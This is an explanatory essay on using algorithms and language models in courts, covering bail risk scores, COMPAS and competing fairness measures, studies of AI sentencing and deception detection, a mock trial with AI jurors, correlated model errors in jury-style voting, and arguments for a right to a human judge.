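In a 1974 study, 50 federal judges in and around New York sentenced defendants from the same 20 files. In one extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine.

Real cases are harder to compare because no two are identical. But many courts assign cases at random, so over hundreds of cases each judge should get a similar mix. Anderson, Kling and Stith compared federal judges this way and estimated that the sentences of two typical judges differed by 17 per cent on average in 1986–87. After Congress introduced detailed sentencing guidelines, the gap fell to 11 per cent. So legislators can reduce disparity without software, though the guidelines left most of it in place.

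*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk predictions, reports extreme differences between judges in asylum cases too, even though cases are assigned randomly. Judges also seem to use less information than they claim. In one bail experiment, a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of three quarters of the participants.

Numbers unrelated to the crime can affect a sentence, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment published in 2006, German legal professionals read a file about a shoplifter and rolled dice loaded to total either 3 or 9. They said whether the sentence should be higher or lower than that number of months, then chose a sentence. Those who rolled 9 chose about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled 3. In court, the sentence a prosecutor asks for could also act as an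 anchor.

The most famous finding about biased judges is probably the weakest. In 2011 Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported that Israeli parole boards granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session and almost none just before a meal break. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied that the order of cases wasn't random, because prisoners without lawyers, who succeed less often, tended to come last. Andreas Glöckner later showed by simulation that much of the drop could occur if boards avoided starting long cases just before a break, since favourable rulings took longer. Hunger may still have some effect, but the argument that human judges are inconsistent is stronger without this study.

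### Predicting who will miss court in New York

The best-known argument for automating bail comes from Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues' *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained a program on past cases from New York City and simulated letting it decide whom to jail. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the program could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. It could also have reduced racial disparities at the same time. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest of the study, explains that the program predicts failure to appear in court, so "crime" here mostly means missing a hearing.

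The program had room to improve on the judges because they released many of the riskiest defendants. They released 48.5 per cent of the defendants the program ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56.3 per cent of those released missed court. Judges seemed to pay too much attention to the current charge. They were most likely to release a high-risk defendant if the charge was minor, and they treated low-risk defendants as dangerous if the charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from all levels of risk, rather than just the next-riskiest.

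A program trained only to imitate the judges also did better than the judges. It had learned their general approach without their variation from case to case.

All such comparisons are difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that this is because the data come from the same decisions that researchers want to improve. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

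Differences between judges partly solve this problem. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss court, and a stricter judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. The court assigns cases at random, so the two judges have similar defendants. Researchers know how all 90 people the lenient judge released behaved, so they can let the program choose the ten riskiest to jail. If seven of those ten missed court, the program would have released 80 people, of whom 11 missed court, compared with 15 for the stricter judge.

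This method can't cover defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to try various assumptions for them. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) stresses that every method of filling in missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. For example, a judge might have jailed a man because he talked in court about leaving the country, even though his written record looked just like those of people who returned to court.

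The size of the gains is therefore uncertain, but judges seem to make avoidable mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a reanalysis of the same data by Ashesh Rambachan, who estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. In the reanalysis, automating only the decisions where judges erred systematically was clearly better than leaving every decision to them, while automating all decisions was better only under some assumptions about how much people mind jailing compared with misconduct.

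### What happens when judges get a prediction

Real courts have mostly given judges a risk score and let them decide, whereas a simulation replaces the judge. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the first randomised field trial of such a score, covering 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The Public Safety Assessment, a simple points system based on age and criminal history, fed into a recommendation either to release the arrestee on a promise to return or to require cash bail. Judges saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases.

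Randomisation gets round the missing outcomes. A judge can make two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who then misbehaves, or requiring cash from someone who would have behaved without it. Nobody can count the second kind directly, but it equals everyone who would behave if released, minus those whom the judge released and who did behave. So

errors = released and misbehaved + would behave − released and behaved.

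The middle number is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same on average in both halves. It therefore cancels out when researchers subtract the errors in one half from the errors in the other.

The recommendation didn't measurably improve the judges' decisions, and it didn't change many of them. Their decisions matched it in 69.9 per cent of cases when they hadn't seen it and in 75.5 per cent when they had.

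Always following the recommendation would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it called for cash bail too often. In cases where judges decided without the recommendation, they required cash from 25 per cent of arrestees, while following it would have meant requiring cash from about 36 per cent. A language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge, though the model was from 2024 or earlier.

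*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a large city on or near the American east coast where judges often override a risk score. It compares each judge's results with what the score would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the score, and nearly 70 per cent made overrides no better than random ones. On average, overriding raised defendants' misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent.

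These two studies may conflict less than they seem to. A score can rank people well by risk and still be attached to a recommendation that is too harsh. Angelova and colleagues held the number of releases fixed, so they mainly tested the ranking. The Dane County trial tested the ranking together with a threshold someone had chosen for cash bail, and that threshold was probably part of the problem.

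The remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the score, but that is only about six of the 62 judges in the sample. They resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they paid attention to mental health, drug problems and money. The weaker judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race. They also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail.

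There is a reasonable case for automating routine bail decisions, at least where a score has already done better than the local judges. Courts would lose the few judges who can improve on the score, unless they identify them. The case for simply giving the score to every judge is weaker. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have so far had modest effects at most. They found no sign that judges rely on them too much, and in Virginia the influence of the advice declined over time.

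### COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment used in American courts, became notorious in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica analysed its scores in Broward County, Florida. According to the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019), ProPublica found similar overall error rates for black and white defendants. But among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had classified 45 per cent of black defendants as high-risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a high score meant about the same chance of rearrest for either group.

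Both sides had their numbers roughly right, which can be shown with arithmetic. In a hypothetical example with two groups of 3,000 people, half of group A and 30 per cent of group B will reoffend. In both groups, the tool flags 70 per cent of the people who will reoffend, and 60 per cent of those it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 1,500 | 900 |
| Of these, flagged | 1,050 | 630 |
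| Everyone flagged | 1,750 | 1,050 |
| Flagged but won't reoffend | 700 | 420 |
| Everyone who won't reoffend | 1,500 | 2,100 |
| False-alarm rate | 46.7% | 20% |

A flag means the same in both groups, but a harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to get one. In general, if *p* is the share of a group who reoffend, *t* the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, then

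false-alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*.

If *v* and *t* are the same across groups, the group with the higher *p* must have a higher false-alarm rate. The only exceptions are tools that flag no harmless people or catch no reoffenders.

A court could insist on equal false-alarm rates instead. To lower group A's rate to 20 per cent while still catching 70 per cent of its reoffenders, the tool would have to flag only 300 harmless people in that group. Of those flagged in group A, 78 per cent would then reoffend, compared with 60 per cent in group B. Members of group B could fairly complain that the court was locking them up on weaker evidence. The tool would also have to predict reoffending in group A more accurately, which may not be possible. If it isn't, the court has to catch fewer reoffenders in group A or accept more false alarms in group B.

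A human judge who was equally accurate would face the same mathematical conflict between the two kinds of fairness, but it would be hard to detect because judges don't publish their predictions. If a court uses a tool, somebody has to choose openly between the two kinds or leave the choice to the supplier.

The reoffending rates themselves may be wrong, because the police don't catch everyone. If 62.5 per cent of both groups reoffended, but the police caught 80 per cent of the reoffenders in group A and 48 per cent in group B, the records would show reoffending rates of 50 and 30 per cent, and the entire difference would come from policing. Courts record missed hearings themselves, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider predictions of missed hearings easier to trust.

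### From a risk score to a prison term

A Wisconsin judge consulted COMPAS when he sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis had denied taking part in a drive-by shooting and pleaded guilty to lesser charges of fleeing from an officer and driving a car without the owner's permission. ABA Journal's *Judged by an Algorithm* incorrectly says the sentence was for the shooting.

In *State v Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not challenge his COMPAS score because the company kept its workings secret, and that his sentence should depend on him and not on statistics about other people. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ruled that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Wisconsin judges can therefore use COMPAS as an aid, but a court that turned the score directly into a prison term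 would break the law.

COMPAS may be quite ordinary despite its secrecy. *Psychological AI* reports that it uses more than 130 undisclosed variables yet predicts no better than inexperienced people paid to guess online. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research suggesting that COMPAS is close to a simple weighted sum. They also think the online guessers had an unfair advantage, because they learned after each guess whether they were right. Judges rarely get such feedback, and people in later studies who got none predicted considerably worse.

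Virginia has also brought risk scores into sentencing, to steer low-risk offenders away from prison. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in which offenders scored as low-risk got markedly less jail time. But judges still decided the sentences, and they appeared to discriminate against black offenders despite the scores.

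### Closer to the average sentence

Newer studies ask language models to choose the sentence instead of a risk score. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), forthcoming in *Justice Quarterly*, compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers sometimes gave the models only the case, sometimes added examples, and sometimes told them to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. Every model also deviated less from the judges' average sentence than the judges did.

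The study uses the judges' average as a cautious benchmark because nobody knows the correct sentence. It argues that a model closer to this average is closer to "any plausible ground truth", but such a model could still be further from the just sentence than the judges typically are. Suppose five judges choose 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years, and a program always gives 5. The program is one year from the judges' average of 6, while the judges are 2.4 years from it on average. But if the just sentence were nine years, the program would be off by four years and the judges by only 3.4 on average. The program is more accurate only if the judges' average is near the just sentence, and nobody knows whether it is.

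Judges can all be wrong in the same direction, and a program that exactly matches their average sentence will repeat their error. Until 1991, English law generally did not recognise that a husband could rape his wife, so the average sentence for doing so in 1985 would have been close to nothing.

Averaging judges' sentences can also produce a sentence that makes no sense. The mathematics magazine Plus describes an English case in which the Crown Court imposed a three-year community order with mental health treatment, and the Court of Appeal replaced it with five years in prison. The courts disagreed about the purpose of the sentence. A compromise of two and a half years in prison would be too little for a judge who wanted punishment and useless to one who wanted treatment.

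Still, the average sentence has some merit. Each judge's sentence reflects both views that most judges share and personal quirks, and averaging removes many of the quirks. A defendant has no reason to accept extra years because of one judge's quirks. A court could get some of the same benefit by having three judges choose sentences separately and taking the mean, which would cut the random spread by about 42 per cent if their quirks were independent. But that would take three times as many judges, and a model is far cheaper.

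Two cases are also too few to show whether a model distinguishes properly between crimes. *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study, found that models' sentences correlated strongly with the courts' own. That is some evidence that the models rank cases sensibly, but a model that doubled every sentence would also correlate perfectly. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making*, which used 150 cases, found that the models agreed with the human decisions in only 56 to 68 per cent of cases and leaned towards rehabilitation, which people who think parole boards are too harsh might count in the models' favour.

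Models whose sentences vary little can still be biased. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* examined 3,236 sentencing recommendations from six models and found that heterosexual defendants got longer sentences on average than LGBTQ defendants. The difference appeared mainly in cases where sexual orientation was relevant to the story, and instructing the models to be fair reduced but did not eliminate it. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested 16 models and found that neither newer nor larger models were significantly fairer in judicial decisions.

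### Mercy and equal treatment

Suppose two women with clean records each steal 2,000 euros from an employer. One weeps in court, apologises and gets a suspended sentence. The other, before a different judge, is too frightened to speak and gets six months in prison. Supporters of automation can say that the second woman was treated unjustly, even if six months is within the lawful range, because she did nothing worse than the first.

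They can add that mercy usually goes to people who know how to ask for it. A defendant with a good lawyer arrives in a suit with a letter of apology, while one with a language barrier may seem cold. Judges have to infer remorse from behaviour that people can rehearse. A system with less discretion might therefore lead to more lenient treatment of the defendants judges find hardest to like.

The American philosopher Jeffrie Murphy raised a deeper problem about mercy, which runs roughly like this:

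1. The facts that move a judge to be merciful either affect what the defendant deserves or they don't.
2. If they do, everyone with the same facts should get the same reduction, and giving it is plain justice.
3. If they don't, the judge is favouring one defendant over others for no good reason.
4. So mercy is either unnecessary or unfair.

For a machine this is convenient. If the argument works, a program that gives everyone exactly what they deserve has no need of mercy.

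Defenders of individual treatment can accept the second step and still deny that anyone can list the relevant facts in advance. One of the women might have stolen to pay for her son's operation, or be the only person her dying father recognises. A table of penalties written beforehand will leave something out, so two people it rates as equal may differ in important ways, and treating them alike would then be unfair too.

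This was a powerful objection to points systems, but language models have weakened it. They can read about the dying father even if their designers never anticipated such a case, though it is less certain how they will use the information. The models that Katz and Zamir tested failed to balance rules against justice, which a sentencing judge has to do.

Another reply to the third step is that perhaps a court can be generous to one defendant without owing everyone the same, just as a creditor who forgives one poor debtor does no wrong to the others. But creditors give up their own money, while a judge acts for the public and for a victim who may object. Many countries deal with this by giving a president or king the power to pardon, which openly depends on one person's choice. A country with automated sentencing could keep that power, but a head of state can't review every shoplifting case.

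Some people think only a person can show mercy, and Roy Ferguson, a judge quoted in ABA Journal, believes AI fails at credibility, empathy and mercy. A six-month sentence reduction is worth the same to a prisoner whether a person or a machine grants it. But an apology means more when the person hearing it could be hurt or moved by it, and a defendant might learn something from a judge who takes his apology seriously. Many sentencing hearings, though, are too short and routine to provide that benefit.

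A possible compromise is to let a program set the longest sentence a defendant can receive and allow a judge only to shorten it. This would prevent the harshest outliers and still let a judge show leniency in cases like the dying father's. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges in Virginia who departed from the advice they were given tended to be more lenient depending on an offender's age, job and marital status, while black offenders got longer sentences. This suggests a weakness in the compromise, since punishment will still be unequal if judges shorten sentences more readily for white defendants. The court could at least measure this easily by recording every reduction from the program's original figure and comparing the reductions by race.

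## Replacing or simulating juries

In serious criminal cases in England and the United States, a jury often decides whether the defendant is guilty. A jury is a group of people, traditionally twelve, whom the court picks more or less at random from the public. The judge explains the law to them, and they decide in private whether the prosecution has proved its case. American juries also decide many civil lawsuits.

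A jury finds the facts, such as whether the defendant was in the shop, and applies the community's standards to words like "reasonable". It can also check the state by refusing to convict, and its members share responsibility for the verdict. Software could plausibly take over much of the fact-finding, but it is harder to see how it could check the state or take responsibility.

### Finding the facts

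Jurors have to decide which witnesses to believe. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, cite earlier reviews in which people, including professionals, often spotted lies no better than chance. Their review covers 25 years of research on programs that classify written or transcribed statements as honest or deceptive. The programs were right 74.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and large language models did no better than older methods.

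A program that correctly classifies 75 per cent of liars and 75 per cent of honest witnesses may beat the average juror, but it is a poor basis for a verdict. If 20 of every 100 witnesses lie, it will flag 15 liars and 20 honest people, so most of the witnesses it flags told the truth.

The average may also overstate the programs' accuracy. Only about 12 per cent of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could verify, and the most common task was spotting fake reviews. In some studies of court hearings, researchers inferred who had lied from the judge's decision. A program trained on such data learns to match judges' decisions, including the wrong ones.

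How often a language model classifies statements as truthful also depends on its instructions. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that several models leaned towards classifying statements as truthful when given a simple prompt. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), models classified more statements as truthful when given the theory that people believe others by default, and usually fewer when given the theory that liars avoid checkable details. These were older models, such as GPT-4o, but someone would have to choose the instructions for newer ones too.

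All these programs assess a statement by its wording. A juror can also compare it with phone records or another witness's account. Software may well be better than people at this kind of comparison, such as checking one man's story against 40,000 emails. The most promising use of software in fact-finding is therefore probably to look for contradictions for the jury to interpret.

### Three AI jurors in North Carolina

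In October 2025 the University of North Carolina's law school staged a mock trial with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jury. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes the case, which law professor Joseph Kennedy based on one he had defended. The defendant, a fictional Black 17-year-old named Henry Justus, stood near a white student while someone else demanded the student's money. The prosecution argued that Justus had helped by boxing the student in. Justus testified that he never moved towards the student and knew nothing about the robbery.

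Law students played the lawyers and witnesses live, and software converted their words to text for the models. The models deliberated over several rounds. ChatGPT leaned towards conviction, Claude argued for acquittal and Grok was "torn", but all three eventually acquitted because standing nearby did not prove that Justus shared the robber's intent. In the real case, a judge had convicted quickly, and an appeal court upheld the conviction.

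The event showed that models can follow a short trial and produce sensible arguments about reasonable doubt. It did not test whether they do this better or worse than people. There was only one case, with no human jury for comparison, and nobody knows whether the real defendant was guilty. The judge in the real case saw the real witnesses, while the models read a transcript of students acting. The law school's article contrasts the acquittal with "consistent human convictions", but it reports only one conviction.

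It is also unclear whether ChatGPT switched sides in response to a better argument or simply went along with the others. The same uncertainty arises when a human juror switches sides.

### What counts as reasonable

Much of the law depends on whether somebody behaved reasonably. For example, a shop has to clean up a spill within a reasonable time, and a jury decides whether 20 minutes was too long. This brings the public's sense of proper behaviour into the law. An ABA Journal article on automated courts quotes a retired trial lawyer who says that AI lacks community standards, and there is now some evidence about that claim.

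Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 500 people and 26 models from six companies 25 questions with numerical answers, such as how many minutes a police traffic stop should take or how many weeks a building project can run late. About half the people gave the reasonable number and the rest gave the ideal one. Each model gave the reasonable number 20 times, without explaining its answer.

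The models' answers were often close to people's. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two sets of answers on construction delays or on how many inappropriate comments a colleague can make before someone should report them. The patterns of answers differed by more than chance would explain on the other 23 questions, but only four of those differences were very large.

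The medians, or middle answers, differed most noticeably where a citizen faced the government or a company:

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a polluting company will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
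| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues conclude that no middle answer from the models was "wildly divergent", which is hard to reconcile with the gap between 10 days and 90. They also suggest that the models favour governments and companies. Another explanation is that the models' answers reflected existing law. US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, and the models were asked for a "legally reasonable" number. Jurors are used for their sense of fairness, and a juror who had never heard of the 90-day period would rely on that to answer.

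The models reproduced the middle of human opinion better than its spread. The spread differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, and the models usually agreed with one another more than people did. Nearly all the models' answers set a landlord's notice at 24 hours. At least half of their answers set the price of a demonstration permit at exactly $50, while half of the people's answers were at least $75 away from the human median. There were exceptions, such as immigrant detention, on which the models disagreed far more than people did.

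A jury needs a spread of opinions. If a city charges 100 dollars for a permit, a human jury will probably include someone who finds this outrageous and someone who finds it trivial, and they will have to persuade each other. A panel of models that all produce the same figure, such as 50 dollars, has no disagreement to resolve, so it turns a legal standard into a fixed rule that no legislature passed.

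The models' answers across all 25 questions were also slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people. For example, the average similarity score was 0.706 for people with a bachelor's degree and 0.687 for those without. Neither the models nor the people were much like a jury. The models all date from 2024 or 2025, and the people were paid online volunteers who answered alone in under seven minutes on average.

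### Refusing to convict

In 1670 a London jury refused to convict the Quakers William Penn and William Mead of preaching to an unlawful assembly. The court locked the jurors up without food and then fined them. One of them, Edward Bushell, refused to pay, and the Chief Justice freed him, ruling that courts may not punish jurors for their verdict. Juries have since been able to acquit people who are guilty under the law and the evidence, which Americans call jury nullification.

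Juries have also used this power terribly. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted two men of murdering Emmett Till, a Black 14-year-old, and a few months later the men admitted to a magazine that they had killed him. People who think such verdicts are typical of nullification will see its loss as an advantage of software.

Eisha Jain, a law professor who discussed the North Carolina trial afterwards, doubted that AI jurors would ever ask, "Why is this a criminal case?" The trial couldn't show whether she was right, because the models had an ordinary legal reason to acquit. A developer could instruct a model to acquit whenever a conviction would be plainly unjust.

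Software with a jury's power to nullify would lack a jury's independence if a ministry ran it, because the ministry would decide how often it could acquit against the government's wishes. Penn's jurors could defy the government because it had not chosen them for their opinions and could not change their minds for them. A jury's nullification also affects only one defendant, and the next jury may disagree. Software that applied the same reason for acquittal to everybody would in effect repeal the law.

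### Sharing responsibility

In *AI is showing up in court cases*, Chakravarti (2026) argues that doubt is part of a juror's work. Jurors know they might be hurting an innocent person, and they imagine themselves in the defendant's place. They also have to consider what kind of doubt they have, since it might mean they should talk longer or that the evidence is too weak. In her view, software only calculates how much uncertainty there is.

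This underrates what software can do, because a model can report that it is unsure and list which missing evidence would settle the matter. But there is some reason to doubt that models understand the standard they apply. The philosopher Matthew Kotzen noticed that models in the North Carolina trial gave confidence scores of around 0.55 while calling themselves undecided. If the score meant a 55 per cent chance of guilt, it fell far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the verdict should have been not guilty.

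Chakravarti's argument about responsibility is stronger. If a convicted defendant turns out to be innocent, the twelve jurors will know that they were responsible for convicting him. Software can't be responsible, so responsibility would move to whoever approved the system, and that person will never have heard of the case. A defendant has reason to care about this difference if the prospect of feeling terrible about a wrongful conviction makes jurors listen more carefully, even though he may not care how they feel afterward. How much it does so is uncertain, since each juror can also leave the worrying to the other eleven.

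### Why eleven jurors can beat one

Groups can also be more accurate than their members. The French mathematician Condorcet published the argument, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. If *n* jurors, where *n* is odd, each reach the right answer with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The sum runs over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors out of *n*. If eleven jurors are each right 70 per cent of the time, the chance that at least six are right is about 92 per cent. More jurors would bring it closer to 100. The theorem works in reverse if jurors are usually wrong. If eleven jurors are each right 30 per cent of the time, the chance that a majority is right is only about 8 per cent.

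If a model always gets the same 70 per cent of cases right and the rest wrong, a vote among eleven copies is also right 70 per cent of the time. Voting can help if the model's answers vary from one run to the next. If each run has a 70 per cent chance of being right on every case, a vote among eleven runs helps as much as a vote among eleven independent jurors. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) makes the general point that repeated votes only converge on a model's most common answer.

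Independence matters even more for unanimous verdicts, which American criminal juries have to reach. Suppose each of twelve jurors has a 30 per cent chance of voting to convict an innocent person. If they vote independently, the chance that all twelve vote to convict is about one in 1.9 million. If they are identical copies of one model and so all vote the same way, the chance is still 30 per cent.

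Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes that *k* voters are worth is roughly

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the average correlation between their errors. For these models *r* was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, practically the same as the best single model at 71.8. Kohli estimates that independent models would have scored about 94. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

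The same thing happened on questions about law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option and could outvote those that were right. Better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors.

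Majority voting can still improve accuracy a little. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model in three ways to classify speakers at council meetings. Each way was right about 85 to 87 per cent of the time, and the majority vote was right 87.7 per cent of the time. A majority vote of three independent classifiers with similar accuracy would have been right about 94 per cent of the time.

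Real jurors aren't independent either. They hear the same witnesses, may share prejudices, and spend days trying to change one another's minds. Kohli estimates that ten people answering the same kinds of question separately were worth between 4 and 6 independent votes. This probably overstates people's advantage, because the estimate treats people as interchangeable, ignoring groups with shared blind spots, and because the study took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Even so, people seem to provide more independent opinions than the same number of models.

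### Simulated panels for lawyers and judges

Software can also imitate jurors without deciding the case. American lawyers sometimes rehearse a case before a mock jury of paid volunteers, and *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) cites prices from a few thousand dollars to about $60,000. A simulated panel costs far less, so clients who can't afford a mock jury can at least find out whether an argument sounds very unconvincing.

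Wu (2026) reports in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* that some lawyers already use simulated juries. Wu had 20 models judge 500 invented crimes while playing twelve jurors with different backgrounds and politics. The simulated jurors were harsher on defendants whose backgrounds clashed with their own, and their politics strongly affected how serious a crime they found. These results resemble research on human jurors, but the study included no human jurors. The profiles given to the models also partly specified how the jurors would judge. One described a liberal juror who had attended Black Lives Matter protests and was likely to emphasise defendants' rights.

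Wu's simulated jurors each decided alone. National Law Review's *AI in the Jury Box* warns lawyers that a simulation can give consistent answers and still be wrong about a real jury, because it leaves out deliberation and local attitudes. The article recommends using AI panels to screen a case before more expensive research. That seems about right, because if the panel is wrong, the lawyer has wasted some preparation but the real jury still decides the case.

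Arbel suggests that judges could use simulated panels too. In *Leonard v PepsiCo*, a judge had to decide whether a reasonable person would take a television advertisement as a real offer of a fighter jet for Pepsi points. She said no and dismissed the claim, but she was not one of the teenagers Pepsi was trying to reach. A simulated panel could have shown her whether her reaction was unusual.

To test whether models can do this, Arbel used them to repeat three experiments originally run on people, generating nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Each decision came from a separate session with no memory of the others, and the version of the story varied between sessions, so the model could not adjust its answers to look consistent. The models reproduced some surprising patterns in human judgment. For example, when people judged whether someone was careless, they gave more weight to what others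 normally do than to costs and benefits, although textbooks emphasise costs and benefits. People also thought hidden fees were more enforceable than fair. But the models were better at identifying which facts matter to people than at estimating how much those facts matter.

A judge could reasonably use a simulated panel to find a consideration she had missed, but she shouldn't rely on it for a numerical estimate of opinion. For that, she can survey real people. Patel and colleagues paid their 500 participants an average of $12.57 an hour for less than seven minutes each, or about $700 in total. A survey that a court would accept needs a more careful sample and costs more, but the cheaper version is enough to show her the spread of real opinion.

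### The case for replacing juries

The best argument for AI jurors is that they could give a trial to defendants who now never get a jury. Most American defendants accept a plea bargain, in which they plead guilty in return for a lighter punishment, and Kennedy suggests comparing "an AI trial to no trial". Jury trials are slow and expensive, so prosecutors and courts depend on these bargains. If software made trials cheap, a defendant with a plausible defence could have the evidence tested instead of risking a long sentence.

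Supporters can add that human jurors are often biased or confused. Arbel cites a study by Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, which found that juries in Florida drawn from all-white pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white ones. ABA Journal cites research by Shari Seidman Diamond in which jurors misunderstood their instructions in 17 per cent of cases. In a long fraud trial, jurors also face months of accounts and emails that few people could remember.

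Most of these problems have remedies that keep the jury. In the Florida study, the racial gap disappeared when the pool contained at least one Black person. Software could answer jurors' questions about their instructions, or build a searchable timeline of the documents in a fraud case. A country that thinks fraud is too hard for juries has other options. In 1986, for example, an official committee in England proposed that a judge and two expert lay members should try complex fraud cases.

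Opponents of replacement can also argue that accuracy is beside the point:

1. A jury's verdict has authority because ordinary people, picked by lot and free to decide as they like, reached it.
2. Software is not one of those people, however well it imitates them.
3. So a verdict by software lacks a jury's authority, even if it is more accurate.

This argument shows that "AI jury" is a misleading name, because a parliament that introduced one would be abolishing juries and would have to defend doing so. A verdict can still have authority without a jury, since judges are not picked by lot and judges sitting alone convict people every day, as one did in Kennedy's real case. Whether a verdict can have authority without any person deciding it, and whether the public would accept such a verdict, are separate questions.

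A court system could instead offer trial by software only to defendants who would otherwise plead guilty, and let them refuse it. But that choice might not stay free. American prosecutors already threaten defendants with much longer sentences if they insist on a jury, and they could do the same to defendants who refuse the software.

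## Whether people have a right to a human judge

Many people would still want a human judge even if a machine judge made fewer mistakes than any person, nobody could tamper with it, and independent auditors had confirmed both. They might want someone who can understand them to hear their case, or want to know the reasons that actually decided it. They might also want a judge who has to answer for the decision, or one who belongs to their own community.

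These four objections are easiest to accept in a murder trial, but two invented cases provide a harder test. In the first, a driver contests a 40-euro parking fine because the ticket machine was broken. In the second, a customer owes a builder 30,000 euros, and the builder can have a machine's ruling next week or a human judge's in five years.

### Being heard

A hearing helps a court get the facts right, but even if an automated court could do that without one, a hearing would still be a way of showing respect. A parent who may lose custody of her children wants the judge to understand what that would mean to her before deciding. Software can reply that it understands, but if it has no experience of fear or loss, nobody has heard her story.

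The driver probably doesn't feel this way. He wants to send in a photograph of the broken machine and have the council cancel the fine, and he wouldn't prefer a sympathetic refusal. Courts often decide small cases without meeting either side, as German judges can when neither side asks for a hearing. The builder would value a hearing more, but he would have to wait five years for it.

This objection supports a right to a human hearing when the decision will change somebody's life. It also supports letting people waive that right, so it isn't a reason to force a human hearing on a builder who cares more about getting paid.

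### The Martian and the syntax monster

The most developed argument about reasons is in "John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster", whose title plays on the names of two US Supreme Court justices, John Roberts and Thurgood Marshall. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues there that an AI judge would be unacceptable even if its rulings matched a good human judge's word for word. In outline:

1. In any legal system worth having, judges must decide on the basis of reasons that at least try to justify the result.
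2. AI systems decide on the basis of statistical correlations, or perhaps of causes, however accurate they become.
3. A correlation or a cause doesn't even try to justify a result.
4. So AI systems can't give valid legal decisions in such a system.

To support the third step, Ebrahimi Afrouzi imagines a Martian who knows the position of every particle in the universe. The Martian can predict exactly what ink a human judge's printer would put on the page, and prints the same judgment. A "syntax monster" produces the same judgment from patterns in earlier texts. Suppose either of them orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can only answer that the particles were arranged in a certain way. That doesn't explain why Tom *ought* to pay, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably leave with a chuckle.

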